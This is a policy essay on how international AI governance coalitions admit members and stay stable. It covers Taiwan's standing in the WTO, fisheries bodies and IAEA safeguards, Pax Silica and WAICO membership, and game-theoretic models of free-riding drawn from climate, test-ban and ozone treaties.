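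The World Trade Organization (WTO) admits states and any "separate customs territory" with full autonomy over its external trade. Taiwan sets its own tariffs and runs its own customs, so it qualifies whether or not it is a state. It joined on 1 January 2002, three weeks after China, as the Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu.

Taiwan has the full obligations of a WTO member. It must keep its tariffs within agreed limits, treat other members' goods without discrimination and accept rulings in trade disputes. It can also bring cases, and it won one against Canada over duties on steel pipe. An AI agreement could copy the WTO's membership test by admitting any territory with full autonomy over its chip factories and data centres. But WTO members mostly check one another through published rules, reviews and complaints. They do not send inspectors into factories, so Taiwan's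 membership shows only that it can accept binding duties.

Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum for trade and economic policy, calls all its members "economies". Taiwan joined in 1991 as Chinese Taipei, together with China and Hong Kong. Taiwan's president sends an envoy to the leaders' meetings instead of attending. APEC's commitments are voluntary, which probably made the compromise easier for Beijing to accept. The same wording would let Taiwan discuss AI safety with other governments but would not oblige it to do anything.

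Fisheries treaties needed more than discussion, because Taiwan has one of the world's largest distant-water fleets and the other fishing countries could not protect tuna without its cooperation. The convention for the western and central Pacific, adopted in 2000, therefore allows a "fishing entity" to agree in writing to be bound by its rules. Taiwan did so, and must apply the commission's catch limits and conservation measures to its vessels. It also takes part in the commission's decisions, and disputes that involve it can go to binding arbitration.

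The Pacific convention also allows its members to board and inspect one another's fishing vessels on the high seas. The commission's procedures extend this to a fishing entity if the other member gives notice that it wants them to apply, so foreign officials can inspect Taiwan's vessels without Taiwan being a state. But these inspections happen outside any state's territory, while an inspection of a chip factory in Hsinchu would happen inside the disputed territory.

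Whether the device works also depends on the organisation using it. The Indian Ocean's tuna commission was set up under the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, so Taiwan cannot become a member, although its vessels fish there. An AI agreement using the fishing-entity model would probably do better to create its own body than to sit under the UN.

The closest precedent for inspections in Taiwan is nuclear safeguards, the checks that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) makes to ensure that nuclear material does not go into weapons. Taiwan ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970 but lost its place in the IAEA in December 1971, when the agency recognised Beijing as China's representative. Inspections continued under agreements that included one between the IAEA, the United States and Taiwan. Taiwan has to account for its nuclear material and let inspectors verify it. The IAEA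 calls the island "Taiwan, China" and describes its relations with the authorities there as non-governmental.

An AI treaty could use a similar arrangement, in which Taiwan would sign a separate agreement with the inspecting body, perhaps with the United States as a third party. Inspectors would check chip production without any statement about who has sovereignty over Taiwan, and Taiwan would accept the treaty's central duties without becoming a party to it.

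However, the nuclear arrangement has depended heavily on American pressure. In 1988 the United States, not the IAEA, made Taiwan shut down a research reactor that Washington suspected of serving a weapons programme. Taiwan relied on the United States for its security and much of its nuclear fuel, so it could hardly refuse. It still needs American protection, but American technology companies now depend on Taiwanese factories.

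Taiwan might also object more strongly to inspections of chip factories than of reactors. Inspectors could learn manufacturing methods that would be very valuable to Chinese competitors, and under the IAEA model China would have a say in the inspecting body while Taiwan would not. The fishing-entity model partly answers this objection because it gives Taiwan a role in decisions. Inspections could also be limited to the information needed to verify a treaty, such as how many AI chips leave a factory and where they go, without covering how the factory makes them.

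Beijing would have to tolerate any such arrangement if China were a party. It has done so for trade, tuna and nuclear material, but in each case the text let it maintain that Taiwan is part of China.

### Hong Kong and Macau

China's sovereignty over Hong Kong and Macau is undisputed, but both have their own customs and legal systems. American export rules used to treat Hong Kong as a separate destination. In 2020, after Beijing imposed a national security law there, President Trump ordered an end to this, and BIS removed Hong Kong from its list of destinations. References to China in the rules now include Hong Kong.

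BIS never did the same for Macau, which still has its own entry and is not in Country Group D:5. A rule that mentioned only D:5 would therefore cover a company in Hong Kong but miss one in Macau. The chip controls of October 2022 had this gap, and BIS closed it in January 2023 because chips sent to Macau could easily go on to the mainland. Although Macau is now named separately, its companies face the same data-centre control as companies in Shenzhen.

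Hong Kong and Macau are WTO members in their own right. Members of an AI agreement that copied the WTO's admission test would have to decide whether Hong Kong and Macau qualified. If both did and every member had one vote, Beijing could influence three votes.

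## How coalitions admit members and what membership means

The WTO admits any territory that controls its own external trade, so Hong Kong and Macau are members. The founders of AI bodies have mostly used other tests, few of which concern chips or frontier developers. A state may qualify because of its political system, its region, or an invitation from the United States or China.

### Four admission tests

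Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, sort international AI bodies by how they admit members. They wrote the paper in June 2026, when WAICO, a Chinese-led organisation in Shanghai, was still only a proposal. To see where it would fit, they used public documents to code it and 14 existing instruments and institutions. They define four admission tests:

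- Shared values: a state must hold certain political commitments before it joins. The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), founded in 2020, ties its work to human rights and its members' shared democratic values.
- Capability: only the OECD's AI principles get this label, and the paper does not explain which capability counts. It presumably means having an advanced economy.
- Region: examples are the African Union's AI strategy and the EU's AI Act.
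- Open to all: any sovereign state may take part, as with the recommendation on AI ethics from UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency.

Guey and colleagues give none of these labels to three of the fifteen cases: the Bletchley summit, the Seoul summit, and a statement by BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. They code all three as "clubs", which is not on their list of tests. The capability label is also doubtful, because elsewhere in the paper they group the OECD principles with texts that tie AI to human rights and democracy.

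They also measured what each body is for. They gave its founding text a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 for its emphasis on each of seven families of principles, and combined five of these scores in an index:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

The index runs from −2 to +3. For example, a text with full emphasis on development and openness, half emphasis on sovereignty and safety, and none on rights would score 2.5 − 0.5 = +2.0. A separate breadth scale runs from 0 for a small club to 1 for a body open to every state. Each case also gets up to five points for formal structure, one each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership.

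| Instrument or body | Admission test | Orientation | Breadth | Formal machinery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | Open to all | +2.0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| BRICS statement on AI | "Club" | +2.0 | 0.40 | 1 |
| China's Global AI Governance Initiative | Open to all | +1.5 | 1.00 | 1 |
| UNESCO recommendation | Open to all | +1.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| UN Global Dialogue and Scientific Panel | Open to all | 0.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
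| OECD AI principles | Capability | −1.0 | 0.50 | 4 |
| GPAI | Shared values | −1.0 | 0.50 | 4 |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Shared values | −1.0 | 0.25 | 3 |
| Council of Europe convention | Shared values | −1.5 | 0.40 | 4 |
| EU AI Act | Region | −2.0 | 0.33 | 5 |

All the bodies with a values test lean towards rights and safety. Guey and colleagues conclude that WAICO would be the first standing organisation to combine open membership with an agenda of sovereignty and development. The only other case, China's 2023 initiative, is a declaration.

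UNESCO's recommendation comes close, however, because it is open to all, has the top score for development, and scores only half a point below the Chinese initiative on orientation. A second coder could make the two orientation scores equal by changing one of UNESCO's component scores by half a point. Guey and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether other coders would agree with them.

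The index is also lopsided. It has three positive terms and two negative ones, so a text that gave full weight to all five principles would score +1.0, the same as UNESCO. The index probably counts openness twice, since a body that advertises it can score higher on both the orientation scale and the breadth scale. This double counting would produce some of the association between open membership and a Chinese-style agenda even if the two were otherwise unrelated.

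The authors chose the fifteen cases for their prominence, from a field where an earlier study counted more than a hundred bodies. Four of the five authors work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and the Chinese government would probably like their conclusion that a second centre of AI governance is forming. They have published their data so others can recode it, but until someone does, the four tests are more useful than the scores.

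### How many members Pax Silica has

Pax Silica, the US-led coalition on AI supply chains, is not among the fifteen cases, and none of the four tests describes it well. The US State Department presented it as a framework for "trusted partners" that have major technology companies or important industrial capacity. These criteria combine a capability test with a judgement about trust, which the United States makes because it invites the members.

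Seven states signed the non-binding Pax Silica Declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025: Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Seven more had signed by early May 2026: Qatar, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), India, Sweden, Finland, the Philippines and Norway. Indian opposition politicians had complained that their country, with its growing chip industry, was missing from the first group.

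The EU, Germany and Greece joined the earlier signatories on 23 June. Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Panama, Paraguay and Portugal signed on 26 June, and Italy followed on 31 July. Most of the first seven signatories had chip factories, chip designers or strong AI companies, but it is harder to say what capability qualified El Salvador.

Published totals differ because people count different things.

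| Who is counted | Total |
|---|---|
| States that signed on 12 December 2025 | 7 |
| States that had signed by 26 June 2026 | 24 |
| States that had signed by 31 July 2026 | 25 |
| Those 25 states and the EU | 26 |
| Those 25 states, the EU and the Netherlands | 27 |
| All of these and the observers (Canada, Estonia and Taiwan) | 30 |

In September 2026, The Straits Times' *Singapore considering invitation to join China-led AI bloc* put the coalition's membership at 24. Twenty-four states had signed by 26 June, so the newspaper may have left out the EU and missed Italy.

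The Netherlands joined on 17 December 2025 as a "non-signing partner", so a list of signatories would leave it out even though it takes part in the coalition. It is one of the most important countries in the supply chain because it is home to ASML, whose lithography machines are essential for making the most advanced chips. Some Dutch officials and companies worried that further restrictions on exports to China would hurt the industry. Estonia's status is unclear because some records list it both as an observer and as having signed the declaration on 26 June. If it did sign, the number of signatory states rises to 26.

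The EU's signature makes membership even less clear. France has not signed, but it belongs to the EU, which has. If the EU's signature counted for all 27 of its members, Pax Silica would include 46 states, including the Netherlands. EU law on the division of powers would help settle whether it does if Pax Silica were a treaty. Because it is a non-binding declaration, the question can stay open, at least until someone attaches a benefit or a duty to membership.

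Thirty-five states backed a separate statement in June 2026. The San Francisco Declaration of 15 November had ten initial signatories, so at least 15 of the 25 states that had signed the original Pax Silica Declaration did not sign the San Francisco text that day. Signing the Pax Silica Declaration evidently did not commit a state to signing the later one.

### WAICO's founding members

China's premier, Li Qiang, announced the plan for WAICO in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish it, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* reports that the signatories included ten African countries, twelve Asian countries, Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. The full list in Supercar Blondie's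 *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries* matches those numbers and also includes Nicaragua.

Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists eight more countries that signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. By November, the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, according to Yicai's *外交部* (2026). Xinhua had used "founding members" for the 29 countries that signed on the first day. China seems to have extended the title to later signatories, perhaps because it gives up nothing by doing so and might persuade a hesitant government to sign.

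Guey and colleagues had made three predictions to test their account. One was that WAICO's members would be mostly developing countries that are largely absent from Western-led bodies. This was broadly right, although several signatories do belong to such bodies. The Business Times' *Waico* points out that none of the 29 signatories was a G7 or EU country.

The paper also predicted little overlap between WAICO and GPAI, which now has 46 member countries and the EU, according to OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*. At least three of WAICO's 29 signatories belong to GPAI: Brazil, Senegal and Serbia. If countries had joined WAICO without regard to GPAI, we would expect about seven to belong to both (29 × 46 ÷ 193 UN members). Three is well below that, but the prediction is imprecise because the paper doesn't specify how much overlap would contradict it.

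The remaining prediction was that WAICO would set no political condition for entry. Xinhua's summary of the agreement mentions the UN Charter and a "people-centered approach" but no test of democracy or human rights. Cuba and Brazil could both sign. However, the summary doesn't say who decides on new applications, how members vote or whether they can expel one another. Those rules will affect how open WAICO is at least as much as the lack of a values test will. An organisation open to every sovereign state would still exclude Taiwan under Beijing's view of sovereignty.

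*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists wider access to AI technologies and safe, ethical AI among its objectives. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) adds joint research and education projects and coordination of national AI strategies. These broad aims would let members cooperate on safety, but none obliges a member to limit a training run or admit an inspector.

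Signing also did not make the 38 countries parties. The Standing Committee of China's legislature approved ratification on 6 November, and the foreign ministry said China was the first to ratify. Russia's government has also accepted the agreement and told its foreign ministry to notify China, according to Tatar-inform's *Кабмин РФ принял соглашение о создании всемирной организации по ИИ*. China is the depositary, the government that keeps the official record of who has signed and joined. Klerk.ru says the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but it gives the same date for the Russian government's resolution, so this may be only the date when Russia's acceptance took effect domestically. Most of the other founders still need domestic approval to become members.

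### Kazakhstan, Singapore and the pressure to choose

Kazakhstan signed the Pax Silica Declaration on 26 June 2026 and the WAICO agreement 20 days later. Kazakhstan wanted access to other countries' experience with AI and help narrowing the technology gap, according to Zakon.kz's *Казахстан стал учредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества по искусственному интеллекту*. The report adds that WAICO's work on governance and standards covers only civilian AI. In September 2026 Kazakhstan was the only country in both groups, according to Sun Media's *新加坡擬入中國主導AI組織 專家憂恐引美國科技制裁報復* (2026).

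Kazakhstan has signed both texts. Some lists say Singapore has too, but it had not done so by early September. On 9 September its digital minister, Josephine Teo, told parliament only that Singapore had received an invitation to WAICO and would consider it. The Chinese ministry counts 38 signatories, one more than the 29 of 16 July and the eight of late July combined. The 38th could be Singapore, but the count alone does not show this.

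Singapore's decision was hard partly because the United States seemed to be adding a condition to Pax Silica. The Straits Times cites a Reuters report of 16 August that Washington was preparing to warn a dozen countries that joining the Chinese framework would exclude them from Pax Silica. It also cites a South China Morning Post report that Chinese officials had lobbied Southeast Asian governments before WAICO was founded and offered them "exclusive privileges".

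Kazakhstan joined both groups before the reported warning, so its case does not show whether Washington would carry out the threat. If the United States tolerates Kazakhstan's double membership but does not allow it for others, a government can learn the real admission rule only by asking Washington. This uncertainty is worse than the confusion over totals because it concerns what a member must not do if it wants to stay in.

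Members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) have joined different groups, and ASEAN has no common position on either WAICO or Pax Silica. Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia and Myanmar signed the WAICO agreement on the first day. The Business Times' *What the new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization means for businesses* attributes the differences within ASEAN more to national needs and technology partnerships than to countries taking sides. Brunei and Vietnam signed two weeks later, so at least seven of ASEAN's eleven members are now in WAICO. Singapore and the Philippines are in Pax Silica.

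### The network of AI safety institutes

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ten countries and the EU agreed to cooperate on the science of AI safety. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes grew out of this agreement and held its first meeting in San Francisco that November. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

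The members are governments, but specialist institutes do most of the work. They compare methods for testing advanced models and have run joint tests. This makes it less clear who qualifies for membership. The EU takes part through its AI Office, which is also a regulator, and France is a member both on its own and through the EU. Kenya joined without an institute comparable to the British or American one.

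Guey and colleagues classify the network as values-gated, and most of its members are democracies with close ties to the United States. But technical capacity and diplomatic convenience probably also mattered. Singapore has a capable institute, and Kenya was the network's only African member. Kenya has since become a founding member of WAICO, so it belongs to bodies that the paper places on opposite sides of the field.

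China took part in the Bletchley summit but is not in the network. In February 2025, Chinese research institutions and universities, including Tsinghua, presented the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to the foreign institutes. Before admitting China, the network would have to decide whether such an association can represent the Chinese government. If it can't, China might have to choose among several state bodies that already test AI models.

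The case for including China is that the network's members study risks that do not depend on where a model was developed. Anyone can download the strongest open Chinese models, so a flaw in one can cause harm in Canada. Chinese testers probably also know things about those models that foreign testers would otherwise have to discover.

But a good test of whether a model can help with a cyberattack may also show an attacker how to get that help. Governments are unlikely to share such tests with a military rival, and they might share less with one another if Chinese officials took part. The network could reduce this problem by inviting China to work on general methods, such as how to test a model in several languages, while limiting tests of dangerous abilities to existing members. China would then be a member for only some purposes, which the network would have to define.

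The institutes have also moved away from the word "safety". The United Kingdom renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the United States turned its own into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

The new name fits what the institutes can do together, which is to measure models and improve the measurements. It also makes a values test for membership harder to justify, since a Chinese laboratory can use the same measurement methods as a Japanese one. But members commit to less under the new name. A government that ignores test results showing danger can say it only promised to measure, whereas it would look inconsistent if it had joined a safety network.

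### The Council of Europe convention

Unlike Pax Silica, the Council of Europe's AI convention is a treaty with formal rules for joining. It opened on 5 September 2024 for signature by the Council's member states, the EU, and non-members that took part in the drafting, such as Canada, Israel and Japan. In the preamble, the signatories also recognise the value of extending cooperation to other states that share their values.

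A state that did not help draft the Council of Europe's AI convention can join only after the convention enters into force. The Council's Committee of Ministers must invite it, and every existing party must agree, so China would need the consent of them all. In practice, the parties' votes would matter more than any written definition of shared values. Signing the convention does not prevent a state from joining other groups. Georgia signed it on the day it opened for signature and signed the WAICO agreement in July 2026.

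Signatories usually need their parliaments' approval before they can ratify the convention. Under its minimum participation clause, five signatories must ratify it, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe, before it can enter into force. It then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period.

The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from members of the Council of Europe. The EU's ratification of 15 May 2026 counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not itself a member of the Council. EU countries have left it to the EU to join on their behalf, so the three will probably be countries outside the EU, such as Albania, Georgia or Iceland, all listed as signatories in the Dutch Treaty Database. If these three and Japan ratified by 10 March 2027, the convention would enter into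 force on 1 July. Canada would still be only a signatory, with no deadline for ratifying.

The parties can also choose how the convention applies to private companies, which build nearly all frontier models. Each party must apply it to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, a party may either apply the convention's principles and obligations directly or take "other appropriate measures" against the same risks, and it must declare which it has chosen.

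If Japan and the EU were both parties, the EU could point to binding duties in its AI Act, while Japan might rely largely on voluntary guidance for companies. Both could claim to comply, even though a developer might face very different demands in the two places. The declarations would at least show which approach each party had taken, unlike a general promise of "appropriate" action.

The convention also has large exceptions. Parties do not have to apply it to activities that protect national security, and it does not cover national defence. Research and development on systems not yet available for use is also mostly outside it, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. An unreleased frontier model that its developer uses internally to write code might therefore fall outside the convention, even if the developer's country is a party.

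This flexibility may be necessary to attract countries with different legal systems. Canada or the United States would find it harder to join a treaty that required them to copy the EU's AI Act. But the flexibility also makes the number of parties a poor measure of what the convention achieves, because two parties can have quite different obligations to control companies.

### What membership buys

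Signing the San Francisco Declaration did not give Singapore, the UAE and Israel unrestricted access to American chips. They signed on 15 November 2026, and four days later a new rule from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) imposed licence burdens on exports to Singapore and on Israel's chip designers. Most shipments to the UAE already needed a licence.

| Country | Coalition | Treatment under American chip rules |
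|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Pax Silica signatory | Licences decided case by case |
| UAE | Pax Silica signatory | Licences presumed for most shipments |
| Israel | Pax Silica signatory | Designers need individual approval |
| Taiwan | Pax Silica observer | Designers can qualify as authorised |
| Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil | WAICO signatories | Licences decided case by case |
| Thailand | No known signature for either | Licences decided case by case |

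At least for the countries in the table, membership in Pax Silica is a poor guide to chip access. The sharpest contrast is between Israel, which was among the first seven signatories of the Pax Silica Declaration, and Taiwan, which has not signed it but whose chip designers have the easier route. Singapore faces the same case-by-case review as Thailand and three WAICO signatories.

This does not necessarily mean that the United States treated its partners badly. The State Department runs Pax Silica, while BIS writes the rules meant to keep chips from prohibited users. A country can be a useful partner for mineral supplies and still have a port through which smugglers send servers to China. BIS had probably drafted most of the rule well before the partners met in San Francisco.

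The UAE's treatment is harder to interpret. BIS gave the UAE relatively favourable terms in July 2026, six months after the country signed the Pax Silica Declaration, so membership may have helped. But a UAE company had also reportedly agreed to avoid Chinese technology in exchange for Nvidia chips, and the country has a lot of money to invest in American projects. Either could explain the terms even if membership had no effect.

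Members may have joined for other reasons. Singapore's government said in January that it saw opportunities for investment and joint work in advanced manufacturing and AI infrastructure. The United States planned to put $250 million into a consortium for energy and mineral supply chains. The Philippines may get its industrial hub. These benefits come from particular projects, so one signatory can gain much more than another from the same declaration.

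According to Sun Media, Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, said that joining WAICO could give Singapore more say over AI standards if the organization proved effective and independent. Miguel Alberto Gomez of the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy saw membership as a way for Singapore to get technology it could not develop alone and to rely less on the United States.

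Teo was more cautious. She told parliament that it was still hard to know which standards organisations would have more influence, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *新加坡将考虑世界人工智能合作组织邀请*. This uncertainty gives a small trading country reason to keep a place in several of them and to avoid any group that would make it leave the others.

If membership gives a state little, the other members have little to take away when it breaks its commitments. The Diffusion Rule offered a clearer exchange, since a middle-tier government could double its country's chip ceiling by signing a security agreement with Washington. Pax Silica could work similarly if BIS presumed approval for chip exports to states that had signed the Pax Silica declaration and met certain safeguards. Singapore would then risk losing that presumption if it ignored the safeguards. But BIS would first need a settled list of members, and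 would have to decide whether to include the Netherlands, Estonia and France.

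## How large a coalition must be, and what doubtful members do to it

An agreement to restrain frontier AI would require its members to give something up, such as a profitable training run, but states outside it would also get some of the extra safety. Economists call it "free-riding" when someone benefits without contributing. They have mostly studied it in environmental treaties, because no court or police force can make a state join a treaty or stay in one. Their models can estimate how many members an agreement needs and what happens if a member turns out not to be bound by it.

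### A model with five members

Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, used two models to study what a treaty can achieve without outside enforcement. In one, states decide once whether to sign, and in the other they meet repeatedly and can renegotiate. In both, treaties achieve little when many states share the problem.

A much simpler version shows why. Each state that contributes pays a cost c, and its contribution gives every state, including itself, a benefit b. If b is smaller than c, no state contributes alone. But the members of a coalition take account of the benefits to one another. If there are k members, each contribution is worth kb to them together, so they contribute only if

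kb ≥ c

Let b = 1 and c = 4.5. Four members would each give up 4.5 to receive 4, so they do nothing. Five members each receive 5, for a net gain of 0.5. If one of the five leaves, the other four stop contributing and the leaver loses its 0.5, so no member wants to leave. No other state wants to join, because a sixth state already receives 5 without contributing and would gain only 1.5 as a member. The coalition is therefore stable with five members.

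In a world of 20 states, the stable coalition's five members gain 0.5 each and the 15 outsiders gain 5 each, for a total of 77.5. If all 20 states contributed, the total would be 310. The stable coalition therefore achieves a quarter of the possible gain. In a world of 100 states, it would achieve 5%.

Larger benefits shrink the stable coalition. If b rises to 2, three members are enough to make contributing worthwhile, so the stable coalition has only three members. With 20 states, it achieves 15% of what is possible. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, Barrett calls it a depressing result that cooperation is often hardest when there is most to gain. But the result depends on the assumptions about costs, and economists have since found other assumptions under which large coalitions are stable.

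### When one of the five is not bound

Suppose five states sign and begin to contribute, but one of them is not bound, perhaps because its parliament never approved the treaty. If that state contributes nothing, it gains 4 and the other four each lose 0.5. When the four find out, they stop contributing and the agreement fails.

The four may suspect this from the start. If they believe the fifth state will contribute with probability p, each expects to gain 4 + p − 4.5, or p − 0.5, so they go ahead only if they think the fifth state is more likely than not to contribute. The fifth state has a reason to leave them uncertain, because it gains 4 if they contribute without it and only 0.5 if it joins in.

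Extra members would protect against this only if they stayed, and each would gain more by leaving. With seven members, two could turn out not to be bound and the other five would still contribute. But each of the seven gains 2.5 by staying and would gain 6 by leaving, since the remaining six would still contribute. Leaving any coalition larger than five makes a member better off by 3.5, because it saves its cost of 4.5 and loses only the benefit of 1 from its own contribution. Members would therefore leave until five remained.

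Even a spare member can weaken the agreement if its status is doubtful, because a firm member may think that it can leave and the others will manage. Take five firm members and a sixth whose status is unclear, and suppose that the sixth state's status would be revealed if anyone left. A firm member that leaves gains 5 if the sixth state is bound and nothing if it is not. A firm member that stays gains 1.5 if the sixth state is bound and 0.5 if it is not. It therefore does better to leave if it thinks the chance that the sixth state is bound is more than one in eight.

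A penalty of at least 3.5 on leavers would hold together a coalition of seven or more members. It would have to apply equally to a state that stays in but contributes nothing. Barrett argues that this takes no extra effort, because the worst a member can do is behave like an outsider, and a threat strong and credible enough to stop states leaving will also deter smaller breaches. He notes that there are "gray areas" between being a party and a non-party. Members can hardly punish a state for being outside the coalition if they cannot agree whether it is.

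### Climate clubs

In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) proposed a penalty of this kind. Members of his club would each set a minimum price on carbon dioxide emissions, through a tax or tradable permits, and would put a uniform percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. A country that did only half of what the club required would still face the full tariff. Nordhaus considers this all-or-nothing rule essential because it leaves each government only two policies to choose between.

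He tested the idea in a model of the world economy with 15 regions, using figures for 2011. In one example, the club's carbon price is $25 a ton, all the other rich countries have joined, and the United States is deciding whether to. Its gains and losses, in billions of dollars a year, are:

| | No tariff | 4% tariff |
|---|---|---|
| United States stays out | +7.0 | −8.6 |
| United States joins | −1.2 | +35.5 |
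| Effect of joining | −8.2 | +44.1 |

The United States does best by letting others cut emissions if there is no tariff, but with a tariff it does much better by joining the coalition, partly because its own tariffs on the remaining outsiders bring in money.

Nordhaus ran the model with four carbon prices and eleven tariff rates. No region joined without a tariff, whatever the carbon price. At $25 a ton, a 3% tariff was enough to get all the possible gains from cooperation, and at $50 a 5% tariff got nearly all of them. At $100, even a 10% tariff did not bring every region in. With medium tariffs, the $100 club produced a lower average carbon price worldwide than the $50 club. Most regions preferred the tariff to such expensive cuts, and with so few members imposing it, the tariff did little harm to the regions outside.

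The model assumes that outsiders do not retaliate, which is generous given that the tariff covers everything they sell to the club. Nordhaus concedes that his tariffs would conflict with existing trade law and proposes that governments amend it.

For frontier AI, the obvious equivalent of the tariff is to deny chips to outsiders, which the United States could do by reserving American chips for members. In *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, Carraro and Marchiori (2004) describe the general method of linking a benefit that nobody can be kept from enjoying, such as a stable climate, to one that only members receive.

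But chips are a strange reward for joining an agreement to limit AI, because they make the agreement easier to break. A state that received 100,000 H100s for promising not to train above a limit could use them to exceed it, whereas open trade, the reward in a climate club, does not make the club's rules much easier to break. An AI club would need inspections before it could hand out chips, its main reward. Withholding chips is also a weak threat against the two states that matter most. The United States does not need anyone's permission to buy American chips, and China has already had to manage with restricted access for years. Ordinary tariffs would affect both countries, though a club that excluded either would have a hard time imposing them.

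### The test-ban treaty's list of 44

A minimum participation clause, like the one in the Council of Europe's AI convention, can protect the states that join first. In the five-state model, a clause requiring five ratifications would keep the first four from contributing at a loss while they waited for a fifth.

In theory, a clause that required seven members should achieve more. If the treaty cannot start without all seven, a state that holds out gets nothing instead of 6, so it prefers to join and gain 2.5. But the other six would still gain 1.5 each by going ahead without it, so they would be tempted to amend the clause, and the seventh state knows this. The clause works only if the others would give up the treaty rather than renegotiate.

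The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, has one of the strictest clauses of this kind. It takes effect 180 days after all 44 states listed in its Annex 2 have ratified it. The Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, describes the 44 as "nuclear-capable states". Seventy-one states signed the treaty on the day it opened for signature in September 1996.

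Thirty years later, the treaty is still not in force. By September 2026 it had 179 ratifications but lacked nine of the 44 it needs, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed without ratifying, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 but revoked its ratification in 2023. Because no listed state has ratified since Indonesia in February 2012, Russia's revocation leaves the treaty one state further from taking effect than it was then. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), from the body setting up the treaty's organisation, gives the dates for each state.

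The list makes clear whose ratification counts, but it gives each of the 44 a veto. North Korea can block entry into force alone. Tonga is not on the list, so its ratification brought entry into force no closer. States that have not ratified can also easily excuse their delay by pointing to one another.

The status of the states that did ratify is hard to describe. Robert Floyd, who heads the preparatory body, told the UN General Assembly that the treaty has 179 parties, but in the strict legal sense it has none because it is not yet in force. Russia is also in an in-between position because, as the Arms Control Association points out, it still has a signatory's duties.

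Even so, the treaty has probably had some effect. States conducted more than 2,000 nuclear tests after 1945 but fewer than 12 in the past three decades, and the tests since the treaty opened for signature came from the three listed states that never signed it. At the end of 2025, 293 of the treaty's 321 planned monitoring stations were certified, including one in China certified that year. But the major powers had other reasons to stop testing, including the end of the Cold War, and they had already done as many tests as they needed for most purposes. On-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty takes effect. In late 2025 the United States and Russia both threatened to resume testing.

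An AI treaty could take effect once its members hold a set share of the world's compute, which would avoid giving named states a veto but still let states with enough compute block it. The United States had about 75% of known capacity in March 2025 and China had 15%, so any requirement above 25% would need the United States, and any above 85% would need China as well. A requirement of 80% would let the treaty take effect without China, even though China's absence might be the main reason other states did not want it to take effect.

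### Trade limits in the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, relies on a threat against outsiders instead of a long list of required members. It bans trade between parties and non-parties in these chemicals and in products that contain them, such as old refrigerators. According to *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008), the parties never had to impose the ban because the threat was enough.

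Governments are often reluctant to carry out the trade sanctions they threaten, because sanctions also hurt their own importers. Barrett thinks leakage made the treaty's threat credible, because it gave the parties their own reason to stop trading with outsiders. The treaty also limits each country's consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports, so a party cannot comply by closing its factories and importing the same chemicals.

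A country could ignore the ban while few others had joined, but once most of its customers were members, staying out became expensive, and more so with each new member. By July 2007, rich countries had also paid $2.27 billion into a fund that covers poor countries' compliance costs. Barrett believes these payments helped make the threat of sanctions fair, since a country might harm the ozone layer without having much interest in protecting it.

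Conditions for the Montreal Protocol were unusually good. The chemicals it restricted were cheap to replace, ozone loss harmed every country, and the companies that made the chemicals were best placed to sell substitutes. But few AI companies would see a cap on training as a chance to sell a substitute.

The treaty's history suggests which trade limits would work for AI. Its drafters had planned a further ban on goods made with the chemicals but no longer containing them, such as electronics cleaned with a solvent. The parties dropped it after experts found it impracticable. An AI agreement could similarly ban exports of chips, and servers containing them, to non-parties. A ban on importing models that a non-party trained above the limit would be like the one the parties dropped, because a customs officer cannot tell from a model's file how much compute was used to train it. It might still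 work against large commercial services, whose developers are known, but not against a model that anyone can download.

Nor would a trade ban stop an AI agent in a non-party from breaking into foreign computers.

### One capable outsider

The five-member model treats all contributions as equal and adds them up. This suits climate change, where a state with 2% of emissions causes about 2% of the problem. It also suits some AI risks. If the risk is that competition makes every developer rush, each developer that slows down helps a little.

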